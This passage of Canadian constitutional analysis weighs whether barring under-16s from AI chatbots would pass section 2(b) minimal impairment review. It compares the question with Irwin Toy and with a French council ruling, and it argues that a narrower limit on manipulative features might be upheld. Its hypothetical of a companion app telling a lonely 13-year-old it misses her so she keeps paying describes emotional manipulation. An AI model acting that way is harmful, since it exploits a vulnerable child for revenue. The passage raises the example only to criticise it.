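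A law that barred under-16s from all AI chatbots, as the Liberal resolution and Kinew's plan would, would be hard to justify under the minimal impairment test. Section 2(b) protects the right to seek information, so a ban would limit that right even if a court decided a chatbot's output isn't protected expression.

The French council's reasoning would apply more strongly to a limit on chatbots. The council objected to a ban that did not consider the risks of particular services, and a limit on every chatbot would cover homework assistants as well as companion apps. The government would also have less research to rely on than it has for social media.

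The government would also have to explain why safety duties weren't enough. That would be harder for chatbots than for social media, because OpenAI controls what ChatGPT writes, while Meta can't fully control what strangers write to a child. Challengers could also quote Miller, who defended leaving a minimum age for chatbots out of the bill.

A narrower rule might be upheld under *Irwin Toy*. A company whose companion app tells a lonely 13-year-old that it misses her, so that she keeps paying, is using emotional pressure on a child. That is much closer to the advertising Quebec banned than a homework answer is. If Parliament limited only features like this, students could still use the rest of the chatbot, and the government would have a good argument on minimal impairment. The government would still need evidence that teenagers are vulnerable to this kind of pressure, because the studies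 in *Irwin Toy* were strongest for children of about six, and most 15-year-olds know that a chatbot is a product.
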